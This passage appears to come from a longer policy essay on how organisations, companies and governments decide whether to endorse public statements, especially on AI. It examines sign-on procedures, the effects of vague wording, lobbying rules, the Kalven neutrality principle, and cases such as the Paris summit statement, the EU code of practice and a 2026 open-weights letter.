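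One person can commit the League in three days because the League has already settled its positions, so the advocacy chair only has to judge whether the letter fits one of them. An organisation that has never taken a position on AI would first have to adopt one, which could easily take months, and by then the organisers will usually have published their list.

The League also lets two coalitions add its name without asking each time. The Minnesota Environmental Partnership, for example, may add it to letters to state and regional bodies about natural resources if the partnership itself, not just one of its members, drafted or approved the letter. The League's office receives the final copy afterwards. An organisation can therefore validly endorse a coalition letter that nobody in its office read before it was sent.

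River Network's *Sample Sign On Procedure* is a template for other organisations to adapt, with blanks for the reviewers' names. It focuses on reasons to decline: the issue may not fit the organisation's goals, the wording or tone may not match its position, or the letter may contain doubtful science or alarmist language. The executive director, the board president or both make the final decision, based on a colleague's recommendation. The template also offers stricter conditions, under which the organisation signs only if it agrees with and can explain every major point.

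A small charity would struggle to apply the tests on science and alarmism to the extinction-risk sentence, because "extinction" sounds alarmist and the charity's reviewer probably can't judge the technical arguments. The reviewer could still check whether many experts share the fear, and the AI Impacts survey of 2023 would be a respectable reason to accept the word.

The International Nursing Association for Clinical Simulation and Learning (INACSL), whose members train nurses with simulated patients, also regulates its members' personal endorsements. Its *Association Endorsement Policy and Procedure* (2024) lets them endorse whatever they like as individuals, but they may not mention their role in the association without the board's prior approval. The policy covers outside products, programmes and services, not political statements, though the rule would work for either. It prevents readers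 from mistaking an affiliation for an endorsement, whereas a disclaimer can only try to correct that mistake. The drawback is that signers lose a title that may be their best evidence of expertise.

INACSL's board votes on endorsements by the association itself. Before voting, it considers how well the request fits the association's mission, how much money and staff time it would require, whether there are legal or ethical obstacles, and whether the people asking are reputable. The board can also make its support conditional. For AI statements, the reputation of the organisers deserves particular attention because they will also write the press release.

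### The statement in the Social Web group's repository

In September 2025 people disagreed about whether the Social Web Incubator Community Group, which had no sign-on policy for such cases, had endorsed a statement. The group is part of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web. Its members work on ActivityPub, the protocol through which Mastodon and other social networks exchange posts. Someone had put the statement, which was about how people discussed ActivityPub and the rival protocol used by Bluesky, in the group's online repository. According to one of the statement's defenders, it asked only that the two camps respect each other, stop spreading misinformation about each other and work together.

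On 6 September Evan Prodromou, a co-author of ActivityPub, asked the group to take the statement down. Nobody had proposed the statement to the group or opened a call for consensus, a 14-day period in which members can object. Emelia (2025), a developer who kept a copy of the statement, replied with a list of people who had co-signed it, including a current and a former co-chair of the group. She said Prodromou was the only dissenter so far among those working on the specifications. Prodromou answered that the group operated by consensus, that it had not published a position statement like this in more than a decade, and that there was no urgency.

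Sean O'Brien, a researcher at Yale Law School, had already signed. In an email, O'Brien (2025) asked to have the signature removed and admitted assuming that the group had approved the text "because it's in the SWICG repo on github". O'Brien offered to sign again if the group approved the statement or if somebody published it outside the group. Emelia removed the name from the personal copy, but O'Brien had to ask separately to have it removed from the version in the repository.

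O'Brien evidently objected to the statement's place in the repository rather than its content, since the same words would have been acceptable on another website. The repository made the statement seem to have the group's backing when it did not, much as a chief scientist's title can make a statement seem to have the company's. The list of chairs and former chairs made that mistake more likely. Groups can easily avoid it by keeping drafts out of official channels or by writing "not endorsed by the group" at the top.

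Consensus rules can also be too slow for urgent statements. A body whose procedure takes 14 days could not have joined "We Will Not Be Divided" while the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was nearing a crisis, because the letter collected most of its signatures within two weeks. An organisation that expects such requests would do better to agree on its positions in advance, as the League does, and keep the long procedure for new subjects.

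### Why a vague text can be harder for an organisation

People often explain the absence of companies and universities from AI statements by saying that organisations avoid vague texts, although vagueness attracted individuals to the extinction-risk sentence. Suppose the organisers of that sentence had asked a professional society of computer scientists to endorse it.

Later readers may interpret the sentence in ways the society never considered. A year after the endorsement, for example, a senator might propose licences for AI developers and name the society among those who want extinction risk to be a "global priority", even though the society has never discussed licences. An individual signatory can explain what they meant, as Bruce Schneier did on his blog within two days. The society has to convene a committee, some of whose members have probably changed, and the minutes may record only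 that the motion passed.

The society then has to act consistently with whatever the sentence now means. If it opposes the senator's bill, the bill's supporters will accuse it of breaking its word, and they may also ask why an AI company sponsors its annual conference. The society could easily have checked its conduct before signing if the sentence had contained a specific demand, such as that developers publish their safety tests, but "global priority" could imply almost anything.

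Members' disagreements also come to light after the vote, when they do more damage, whereas a specific text would have brought them out beforehand. Suppose 8,000 of the society's 10,000 members approve the sentence in a ballot. Half of those 8,000 take it to mean more money for safety research, and the other half take it to mean a halt to training larger models. The sentence has 80% support, but no more than 40% of members support either meaning. When the senator's bill forces the society to choose one, thousands of members will feel that it has misrepresented them.

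Finally, an organisation can't easily add a caveat. Russell printed two signers' reservations beneath the list in 1955, but most organisers don't do this. A society can't publish its own caveat without another round of approval, which is unlikely to be quick if members couldn't agree on what the sentence meant.

An organisation that followed River Network's requirement to be able to explain every major point would catch this problem early. But the argument depends on somebody holding the society to the sentence, and most endorsements attract no attention after the first week. The argument also leaves out some of the ways an organisation can add a caveat. For example, it can publish its own position on the day it endorses, as Anthropic did for "Pacing the Frontier", if it has prepared one in time.

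### Why a vague text can be easier

The opposite argument is that an organisation risks little by endorsing a vague text, because the text commits nobody to anything. *Pitching the Big Tent of Corporate Citizenship* recounts that in August 2019, 181 chief executives, including those of Amazon, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Walmart, signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives. They promised to lead their companies "for the benefit of all stakeholders", abandoning the principle that shareholders come first. They did not say what a company should do when higher wages would mean lower dividends.

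Two law professors, Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, later asked the companies whether their boards had approved the decision to join. Of the 48 that answered, only one said its board had. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the executives had not expected the statement to change how they ran their companies. That seems right, because an executive who meant to change a company's purpose would hardly have left out the board. Because the statement was vague, the executives could sign it without the usual approval and without committing to anything.

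A case from April 2021 gives some support to both arguments. *Kalven For Corporations* (Casey and Ginsburg, 2024) describes a newspaper advertisement headed "We Stand for Democracy", in which companies, law firms and chief executives opposed "any discriminatory legislation" on voting. The text was general enough for hundreds to sign. Major newspapers then singled out companies that hadn't, including Walmart, so not signing had a downside too. Walmart's chief executive told employees that the company was "not in the business of partisan politics", but added that broad participation and trust in elections were vital.

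Walmart was willing to support the principle in its own words but not in the joint text. The advertisement named no bill, but it appeared during a fight over new state voting laws, and the New York Times described it as opposing strict limits on voting. Readers had already decided what the vague wording meant, and Walmart apparently didn't want to be associated with that interpretation.

### Lobbying rules and legal risk

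American tax law gives charities a reason to prefer general texts. A charity that receives tax-deductible donations may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities. Because the threshold for "substantial" is unclear, many charities choose an alternative test that sets a limit in dollars. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its charitable purposes each year, 15% and 10% of the next two $500,000 portions, and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year on those purposes may therefore spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying.

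Lobbying, for this purpose, means supporting or opposing specific legislation in a message to lawmakers, or urging the public to contact them about it. "Congress should pass this bill" counts, but "AI risk should be a global priority" doesn't, because it refers to no legislation. A proposed treaty counts once the president's representatives have begun to negotiate it, so the Global Call for AI Red Lines probably didn't count, because it asked for an agreement that nobody was yet negotiating. Asking a government agency to write a regulation generally doesn't count either.

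The limits rarely stop a charity from signing, since a few hours of staff time cost almost nothing compared with $250,000. They matter more to private foundations, which pay a heavy tax on any money they spend on lobbying, and to charities whose grants exclude lobbying. Under LWVMN's own rules, its pre-approved coalitions may add its name to letters lobbying on federal legislation only with the national League's approval. A separate rule completely bans charities from supporting or opposing candidates for office.

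For companies, too, general language is legally safer than factual claims. Investors who sue over a misleading statement usually lose if it was only vague optimism, because US courts call this "puffery" and assume that nobody relies on it. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, so a company asked to endorse a text claiming that "developers test every model for dangerous capabilities before release" ought to check that it tests all of its own.

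Under competition law, rival companies that promise one another to stop training larger models may be illegally agreeing to restrict output, even if they do it for safety. They are generally free, however, to ask the government jointly to impose the same limit on all of them. A company's lawyers will therefore find it easier to approve "governments should require a pause" than "we will pause if the others do".

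Public positions can also provoke shareholders and politicians, though shareholders have had less success. After the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the occupied Palestinian territories, a pension fund sued its parent company, Unilever, for not disclosing the boycott to investors. Unilever won, but Casey and Ginsburg also report that North Carolina blacklisted Ben & Jerry's and sold the state's investments in Unilever. A company that depends on government contracts should probably worry more about a reaction like North Carolina's than about a shareholder lawsuit.

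### When each effect should prevail

Whether vagueness deters an organisation or attracts it depends mostly on circumstances that the drafter doesn't control.

| Circumstance | Vagueness should deter | Vagueness should attract |
|---|---|---|
| Political context | Readers will connect the text with a current bill or dispute | No decision on the subject is near |
| The organisation's own work | It will soon have to act on the subject | Its work hardly touches the subject |
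| Members | They like the words but disagree about what follows from them | They agree, or have no say |
| Approval | A committee must be able to explain every point | One executive can decide |
| Staying away | Few people would notice | Reporters will list the absentees |

The political context probably matters most. Without a bill or a dispute, nobody has much reason to ask what an endorsement meant, and the society of computer scientists would never have had to choose between its members. But an organisation can't be sure that no bill or dispute will arise, because AI policy has changed so quickly since 2023 that people may read a harmless general statement as a position on a bill within months.

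Besides adding detail, a drafter can limit what endorsers commit to, which is what the society needed. This can be done without adding any policy: "Endorsing organisations support this general aim and take no position on particular legislation." The sentence above it can stay as vague as before. The society would still have members who wanted more, but the senator could no longer claim its support.

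### The case for staying neutral

Some organisations avoid these problems by not endorsing statements at all. The University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967) contains universities' most developed argument for this. The university's president had appointed a committee under the law professor Harry Kalven Jr. to define the university's role in political and social action. The controversies it reviewed included the university's practice on sharing male students' class ranks with military draft officials.

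Kalven's committee began with the purpose of a university, which is to discover, improve and spread knowledge. This requires people who are free to disagree, including with their colleagues. The committee argued that a university can't take a collective position on a public issue without "censuring any minority who do not agree". It should therefore be "the home and sponsor of critics" and leave the criticism to its professors and students, who are free to take part in politics as individuals. On this view, a university should not sign the pause letter, though its professors may.

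The committee allowed exceptions. A university should defend itself when society threatens its mission or free inquiry, so it could properly oppose a law that banned professors from publishing AI research. It also has to act as an institution when it owns property, accepts money, awards honours or joins other organisations. University presidents are a harder case, since people listen to them mainly because of their office. FIRE, an American free-speech group, says the report offers guidance on how college leaders can speak for themselves.

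The main objection is that a university takes sides through what it does, even when it says nothing. A university that invests in an AI company or takes its research money still supports the company when it stays silent. Members of Kalven's committee disagreed about this. Most accepted that in exceptional cases such activities might conflict so badly with "paramount social values" that the university would have to weigh the consequences. The economist George Stigler, in a separate comment, wanted the university to behave honourably as an employer and owner but never to use those roles to promote moral or political values.

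The dispute has returned whenever students wanted the university to sell investments. Kalven's son, the journalist Jamie Kalven, wrote that students contacted him because of his surname during the genocide in Darfur, when they were campaigning for divestment from companies doing business in Sudan. The report was still the framework for that debate 40 years after his father's committee wrote it.

The objection is strong when it concerns a university's own investments and contracts, but much weaker when it concerns a decision not to sign a petition. A university doesn't help anyone build superintelligence by declining to endorse a treaty on it. It can stay neutral about the treaty and still owe its students an explanation of why it accepts an AI company's money.

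Kalven's argument doesn't apply to an advocacy group, whose members join because of its positions. Companies are somewhere between universities and advocacy groups. Casey and Ginsburg suggest that companies adopt a modified version of Kalven's approach and decide in advance when they will speak. A manager can then turn down a request by pointing to a rule, without revealing the company's view of the issue.

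Disney had reason to want such a rule in 2022, when Florida passed a law that critics called "Don't Say Gay". Its chief executive first kept silent, then explained the silence to employees, then announced that the company had opposed the bill all along. This antagonised the employees and the state's governor, whose government retaliated. By contrast, Casey and Ginsburg found no sign of a major backlash against Apple after its chief executive attacked Indiana's religious-freedom law in 2015.

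### What an endorsement did to trust in Nature

The best experimental evidence that an endorsement can harm the endorser concerns the scientific journal Nature, which endorsed Joe Biden for US president in October 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an online experiment with 4,260 Americans in July and August 2021. A randomly chosen half read a summary of the endorsement with a screenshot of the article, while the rest read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang compared the two groups' trust in Nature separately for supporters of Biden and of Donald Trump, excluding the roughly 9% who preferred someone else.

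Among Trump supporters, trust that Nature was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. A drop of that size would take someone from the middle of a group to about the 20th percentile. Their trust in Nature's impartiality fell by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust rose much less, by 0.11 for being informed and a statistically insignificant 0.05 for impartiality. Across all 3,885 people in the analysis, trust that Nature was well informed fell by an average of about 0.27 standard deviations, even though Biden supporters outnumbered Trump supporters by three to two.

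Zhang also tested whether people acted on their distrust. Participants could ask for articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19, from Nature, the Mayo Clinic, news websites or any combination of these. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had read about the design asked for Nature's article, and the share was 14.2 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. The latter group also trusted American scientists in general slightly less, rating them 0.13 standard deviations lower on being informed and 0.16 lower on being unbiased. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

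Surprise seems to have played a part. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that Nature would endorse a candidate lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had endorsed one. This suggests that they learned something about the journal and were not just annoyed to be reminded of politics. An organisation that often takes positions would presumably lose less trust by taking another.

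Unlike this endorsement, most AI statements don't ask readers to vote for anyone. Zhang cites an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, who found that scientists lost little or no credibility by advocating climate policies. Climate policy also divides Americans by party, so the harm to Nature probably came more from backing a candidate than from taking a position. The Statement on Superintelligence was even less partisan. Its signers included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama and Biden.

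The experiment is also limited to one very famous journal and to reactions measured within minutes, which may have faded. It does not support a general rule that organisations lose trust by endorsing AI statements. But it is a good reason for a scientific society to be careful if one party adopts an AI bill as its own, particularly if the society has never endorsed anything before. It is also a reason to ask what the endorsement would achieve, since Nature's readers lost trust in the journal without changing their minds about the candidates.

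### How organisers handle organisations

Organisers who want support from both individuals and organisations can collect signatures and endorsements separately. The Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematical research, written by mathematicians and published on 2 June 2026, does this. Under its *Terms of participation*, individuals may sign only as themselves and can withdraw at any time, and the organisers won't transfer their signatures to a revised version. Its *About this website* page directs institutions to an organiser, Jim Portegies, instead of the form. The website shows institutional endorsements separately and leaves them out of the signature count, which stood at 2,616 individuals in June.

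The responses of mathematical societies to the Leiden Declaration help show what makes organisations endorse, since all of them considered the same text. The International Mathematical Union (IMU) endorsed it on the day of publication. The IMU's secretary general, Christoph Sorger, explained in *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) that its executive committee and its committee on publishing had followed the drafting closely. Work on the declaration had begun with a conference in September 2025, so the decision had taken months.

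The European Mathematical Society (2026) took until 5 August to decide not to endorse the declaration. Its executive committee cited the wide range of views among mathematicians and in its own discussions, the speed at which AI was changing, and the need for more attention to the opportunities it offered. The committee did not cite vagueness as a reason, and the declaration, which runs to several pages, gave members many specific recommendations to disagree about, such as that mathematicians disclose their use of AI tools.

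The IMU endorsed the declaration and the European Mathematical Society did not, although their judgements of it were almost the same. In an editorial, Sorger (2026) called it a "timely, serious and balanced contribution" to a discussion that was only beginning, and did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. The European Mathematical Society called it "a valuable contribution to an essential and timely discussion", but evidently doubted that it was balanced. A favourable overall judgement was enough for the IMU to endorse the declaration, while the European committee seems to have wanted broader agreement with the content.

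Other organisations chose something in between. The Edinburgh Mathematical Society (2026) "welcomes" the declaration, and the London Mathematical Society (2026) summarised it and linked to its own policy on AI and publications. The Leiden Declaration's *News* (2026) page lists the London society among those that made announcements, separately from supporters such as the Mexican, Norwegian and Turkish mathematical societies. It also quotes an editorial in Nature, which "wholeheartedly endorses" the declaration, even though an earlier endorsement had caused the journal trouble with Trump supporters.

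The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which opposes judging researchers by the journals they publish in, lets organisations sign but checks who is signing for them. According to DORA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a president, provost or dean can sign for a university or one of its units, but a professor can't. An editor-in-chief can sign for a journal, but an associate editor can't. Other organisations need a chief executive or someone in a similar role to sign. DORA has said that approval may take a few weeks.

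A signatory's job title shows that they could plausibly commit the organisation, but not that they followed its rules. A chief executive who needed the board's approval and didn't get it would still pass a check of job titles. An announcement from the organisation itself would be better evidence, and DORA now requires something similar.

Since 1 January 2025, an organisation has had to submit a public statement when it signs DORA. Before then, DORA asked for a statement but approved signatures without one, expecting it to come later. After ten years, DORA's staff wanted organisations to move from agreeing with the principles to carrying them out, so the statement should describe how far an organisation has got with its reforms and how it hopes to improve. DORA also planned to ask as many earlier signatories as it could reach to publish a statement by January 2026.

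This requirement removes much of the risk of endorsing a vague text. The organisation explains how it understands the principles before others can do so for it, members can debate a specific proposal before the decision, and the statement has room for caveats. The requirement also makes an empty endorsement harder, because someone has to write down what will change. A company endorsing the extinction-risk sentence might have had to publish how much it would spend on safety research and what test results would lead it to delay a model. Fewer companies would probably have endorsed the sentence, but outsiders could have checked whether those that did kept their word.

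## When AI companies and governments sign or refuse

If organisations avoid vague texts, companies and governments should turn down general declarations and sign detailed ones. Four AI texts from 2025 and 2026 are a rough test of this: the closing statement of a summit in Paris, a European code of practice for AI developers, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and the July 2026 letter supporting open-weight models.

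### The Paris statement

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, the third in a series of international meetings on AI that Britain began in 2023. The closing statement sets out six priorities, including wider access to AI, "sustainable" AI and closer international cooperation on governing it. It makes few, if any, demands. The governments "recognize the need" for dialogue and "take notes" of discussions held elsewhere. Some of the more concrete items, such as a platform for public-interest AI, had already begun.

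The copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, including China, India and Japan, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United Kingdom and the United States did not sign.

Britain said it did not sign because the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later, Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, gave the same two reasons in almost the same words in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. This is the only refusal considered here in which an organisation cited something like vagueness as its main reason.

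This may not have been the government's only reason. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly" the government disagreed with. A British government source quoted by PYMNTS complained about specific language in the text that the UK had been unable to amend. Heise's *AI summit in Paris* cited reports that the UK saw little point in a joint declaration without the Americans and did not want to oppose them. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

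Britain had an interest in staying close to the United States, which was about to put tariffs on British steel. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance of working with American partners. This doesn't prove that the government's stated reason was insincere. The government signed other agreements at the same summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it wasn't boycotting the event.

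The US government gave no formal reason for not signing, according to the Law Gazette. An unnamed official told the Financial Times that the US disagreed with the wording on international collaboration and multilateralism, The Wire reported. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment also put the Americans off. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

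The strongest complaint about vagueness came from a nongovernmental group, the Future of Life Institute. It urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered extremely vague and unambitious, but 58 countries signed. A group that wants binding rules has good reason to worry about a weak declaration, since governments can cite it as evidence that they have acted.

### New Delhi, a year later

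The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, produced another general text, and both governments endorsed it. By 24 February, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). They included Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, which suggests that the text contained little to dispute.

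The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published in full by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, is no clearer than the Paris statement about what governments should do. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its signatories mostly "take note" of things such as a charter on access to AI and a playbook on training workers. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

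The New Delhi declaration changed the subject matter and avoided most of the language that had reportedly put the Americans off the Paris statement. It never uses the word "governance", which appears five times in the Paris statement, and it also leaves out "inclusive", "sustainable" and "human rights". Instead it refers to respect for national sovereignty and national laws.

The day before the declaration came out, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP reported in SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the US endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal international bodies. This seems right, and it implies that the declaration's lack of commitments helped make it acceptable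 to Washington.

Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration is harder to reconcile with its reason for refusing the Paris statement, which was a lack of practical clarity on global governance. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention governance at all, so by that standard it should have been less acceptable. One defence is that a text only needs to be clear about what it promises. The Paris statement promised cooperation on governance without explaining what that meant, so Britain might later have been held to somebody else's interpretation. The New Delhi declaration didn't carry that risk because it promised nothing on governance.

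A simpler explanation is that the United States signed this time. The wording and the American position changed together, so Britain's two decisions can't show which change mattered more to it.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Gemini, is far more detailed. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and others, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting each model, and the copyright chapter helps developers set up a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter sets out how developers of the most advanced models should manage "systemic risks", meaning the large-scale dangers such models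 could create.

Signing the code is a voluntary way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Whether or not they sign, the Act already requires developers to document their models, respect copyright and, for the most advanced models, manage systemic risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains what difference signing makes, and requires the signing form to come from someone with the authority to bind the company.

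| | Company that signs | Company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the AI Act | Apply | Apply |
| How it shows compliance | By following the code | By other means, which it must report and explain, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's |
| What the Commission does | Concentrates on checking that the company follows the code | May ask more often for information and for access to test its models |
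| If it changes its mind | It can withdraw at any time | It can sign at any time |

The Commission also promised that, at the start, it would treat signers that had not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signers could expect smaller fines and less scrutiny.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion, so a small reduction for following the code would be worth a great deal to a company like Google.

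The Commission currently lists twenty-one companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Google signed but warned that the European rules could have unintended consequences (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

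Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also thought the rules would hold back the development of advanced AI in Europe.

Kaplan's complaint about going beyond the Act is an objection to precision, because a general promise to build AI responsibly would have given Meta's lawyers no specific measure to compare with the law. His other complaint was about uncertainty, which is usually what people dislike in vague texts. But a long document can also be unclear at the points that matter to a particular company, and its length gives lawyers more such points to find.

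Meta was still bound by the AI Act after refusing to sign the code. Refusing let it avoid any extra duties in the code and left it free to defend its own reading of the law, but it had to explain itself to the Commission. That could be a sensible choice for a company that has a large legal department and expects to disagree with the Commission anyway.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an over-reach, as The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. xAI gained the easier way of showing compliance for that chapter alone, and has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Limits on the use of copyrighted material would be expensive for a company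 that trains models on huge amounts of text, so its interest matches its objection fairly closely.

The code's division into chapters made this compromise possible. Britain said it "agreed with much" of the Paris statement, but it could not sign only the parts it liked. A drafter who expects organisations to disagree about one section of a long text could let them endorse sections separately, as the EU did.

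How much companies gain from signing is still uncertain. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. For more than a year before that, lighter scrutiny was only a promise, and companies that signed in 2025 did so without knowing how the regulator would behave.

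### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Red Lines petition asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but it does not define the red lines. The website offers examples, such as banning AI systems from launching nuclear weapons or copying themselves without permission, but the organisers say the campaign does not endorse any specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

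An organisation that endorses the petition therefore supports a binding treaty whose contents are unknown. This vagueness does not seem to have deterred many organisations. The campaign counts more than 90 as supporters, up from 70 at the launch, along with over 300 individuals.

Most of the organizations on the list are nonprofits. Many work on AI safety, including the Center for AI Safety and student groups at Georgia Tech and in Wisconsin. Others defend digital rights, protect children online or promote democracy. The list also includes think tanks, such as Demos in Britain, and research institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. The Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication appears twice, so there are slightly fewer organizations than entries.

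The University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory signed too, although the university's Kalven report advised the university to stay neutral on public issues. Someone skimming the list could easily mistake the laboratory's signature for the university's.

Companies are a minority of the signatories, and most are small. The TIC Council, a trade association for firms that test, inspect and certify products, is one of the business groups with an evident interest, because an agreement with enforceable limits would presumably create work for its members. Z.ai is the only company among the signatories whose own models a treaty might restrict. Its reasons for signing are not public.

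The employers of the best-known industry signers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* did not sign it. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists three "industry leaders and executives": Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the organisations that signed. The individual signers also include Peter Norvig, a director of engineering at Google, and Dan Hendrycks, who is listed as an adviser to xAI and Scale AI, which did not sign either.

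No public explanation from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has come to light, so attributing their absence to the petition's vagueness is speculation. The companies do accept some red lines of their own. In Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to define thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, and OpenAI's safety framework includes a commitment to stop development in certain circumstances until better safeguards exist. But a company can revise its own thresholds, which it couldn't do with a treaty. This gives all three companies a reason not to sign that is unrelated to vague wording, and a more precise petition with strict limits might have appealed to them even less.

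### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Kimi K3, a free-to-download model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had come close to the best American models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, used his first post on X to promote a letter against restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that the first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta and IBM, and that none sold access to a closed frontier model.

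Most of the letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a general argument that open-weight models widen access to AI, increase competition and give customers more control. It also calls on policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", help startups and researchers get computing power, and invest in shared datasets and tools. A supporter of some future restriction could always argue that it was no longer premature.

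The letter is most specific about distillation, which means using one model's outputs to help train another. It defends distillation as a normal technique but accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern. It does not name a bill or mention China.

Companies joined quickly. Willison reported 235 signatories on 2 August, nine days after publication, and Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day. Most of these companies can't have held long internal debates first. The signatories include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the food-delivery company DoorDash and the cable company Comcast. Germany's Siemens, Finland's Nokia and China's Lenovo also signed, though the letter is about American leadership.

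The letter fits poorly with the idea that organisations avoid general texts during a live political dispute. Everyone knew which dispute it concerned, and companies signed for that reason. The policy that readers are likely to associate with a text can encourage an organisation to sign or discourage it from signing, depending on whether it wants that policy.

Many signatories had obvious commercial reasons to oppose a ban. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies such as Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, benefit from cheaper and more adaptable ones. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told her that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". These interests don't make the companies' arguments wrong, but they do mean that the 270 signatures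 are much stronger evidence that many businesses want to use open models than that the models are safe.

The decisions by OpenAI and Google to sign are harder to explain. Both earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* counted them, with Anthropic, among the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. They did not sign the letter at first, but did so within days. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have feared a government that decides which models companies can offer. Both companies also release some open-weight models, and by that weekend not signing had itself become news.

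Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was then the only frontier AI company missing from the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic still didn't sign, even though signing would have required nothing of it and staying away damaged its reputation with developers and officials.

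### A position paper instead of a signature

On 27 July Anthropic published its own position on open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the paper in the first person, but he made clear that he was also speaking for the company by summarising "my and Anthropic's position" near the end.

The paper begins with the accusation that Anthropic had called for a ban on open-weight models. Amodei denied that it ever had, and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping the people most likely to misuse the models.

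He then proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment away from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Amodei agreed with the letter that open models widen access, help competition in some uses and give customers more control. He rejected its claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

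Amodei objected to factual claims he considered unproven. But the letter says that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety and doesn't use the word "necessarily", though it states more firmly that open models "broaden defensive capability". So Amodei was partly arguing against the strongest reading of a general text. Most of the 270 signatories could presumably have answered that they meant something weaker, and there is no way to tell what all of them meant.

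The letter recommends dealing with abuses of distillation through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", and Amodei repeated the phrase with approval. The companies behind the letter wanted to protect distillation, a common technique, from broad restrictions, while Anthropic wanted a crackdown on Chinese companies that it accuses of copying its models. Because the phrase suited both aims, it could have worked in a joint statement, but it would have given lawmakers little guidance.

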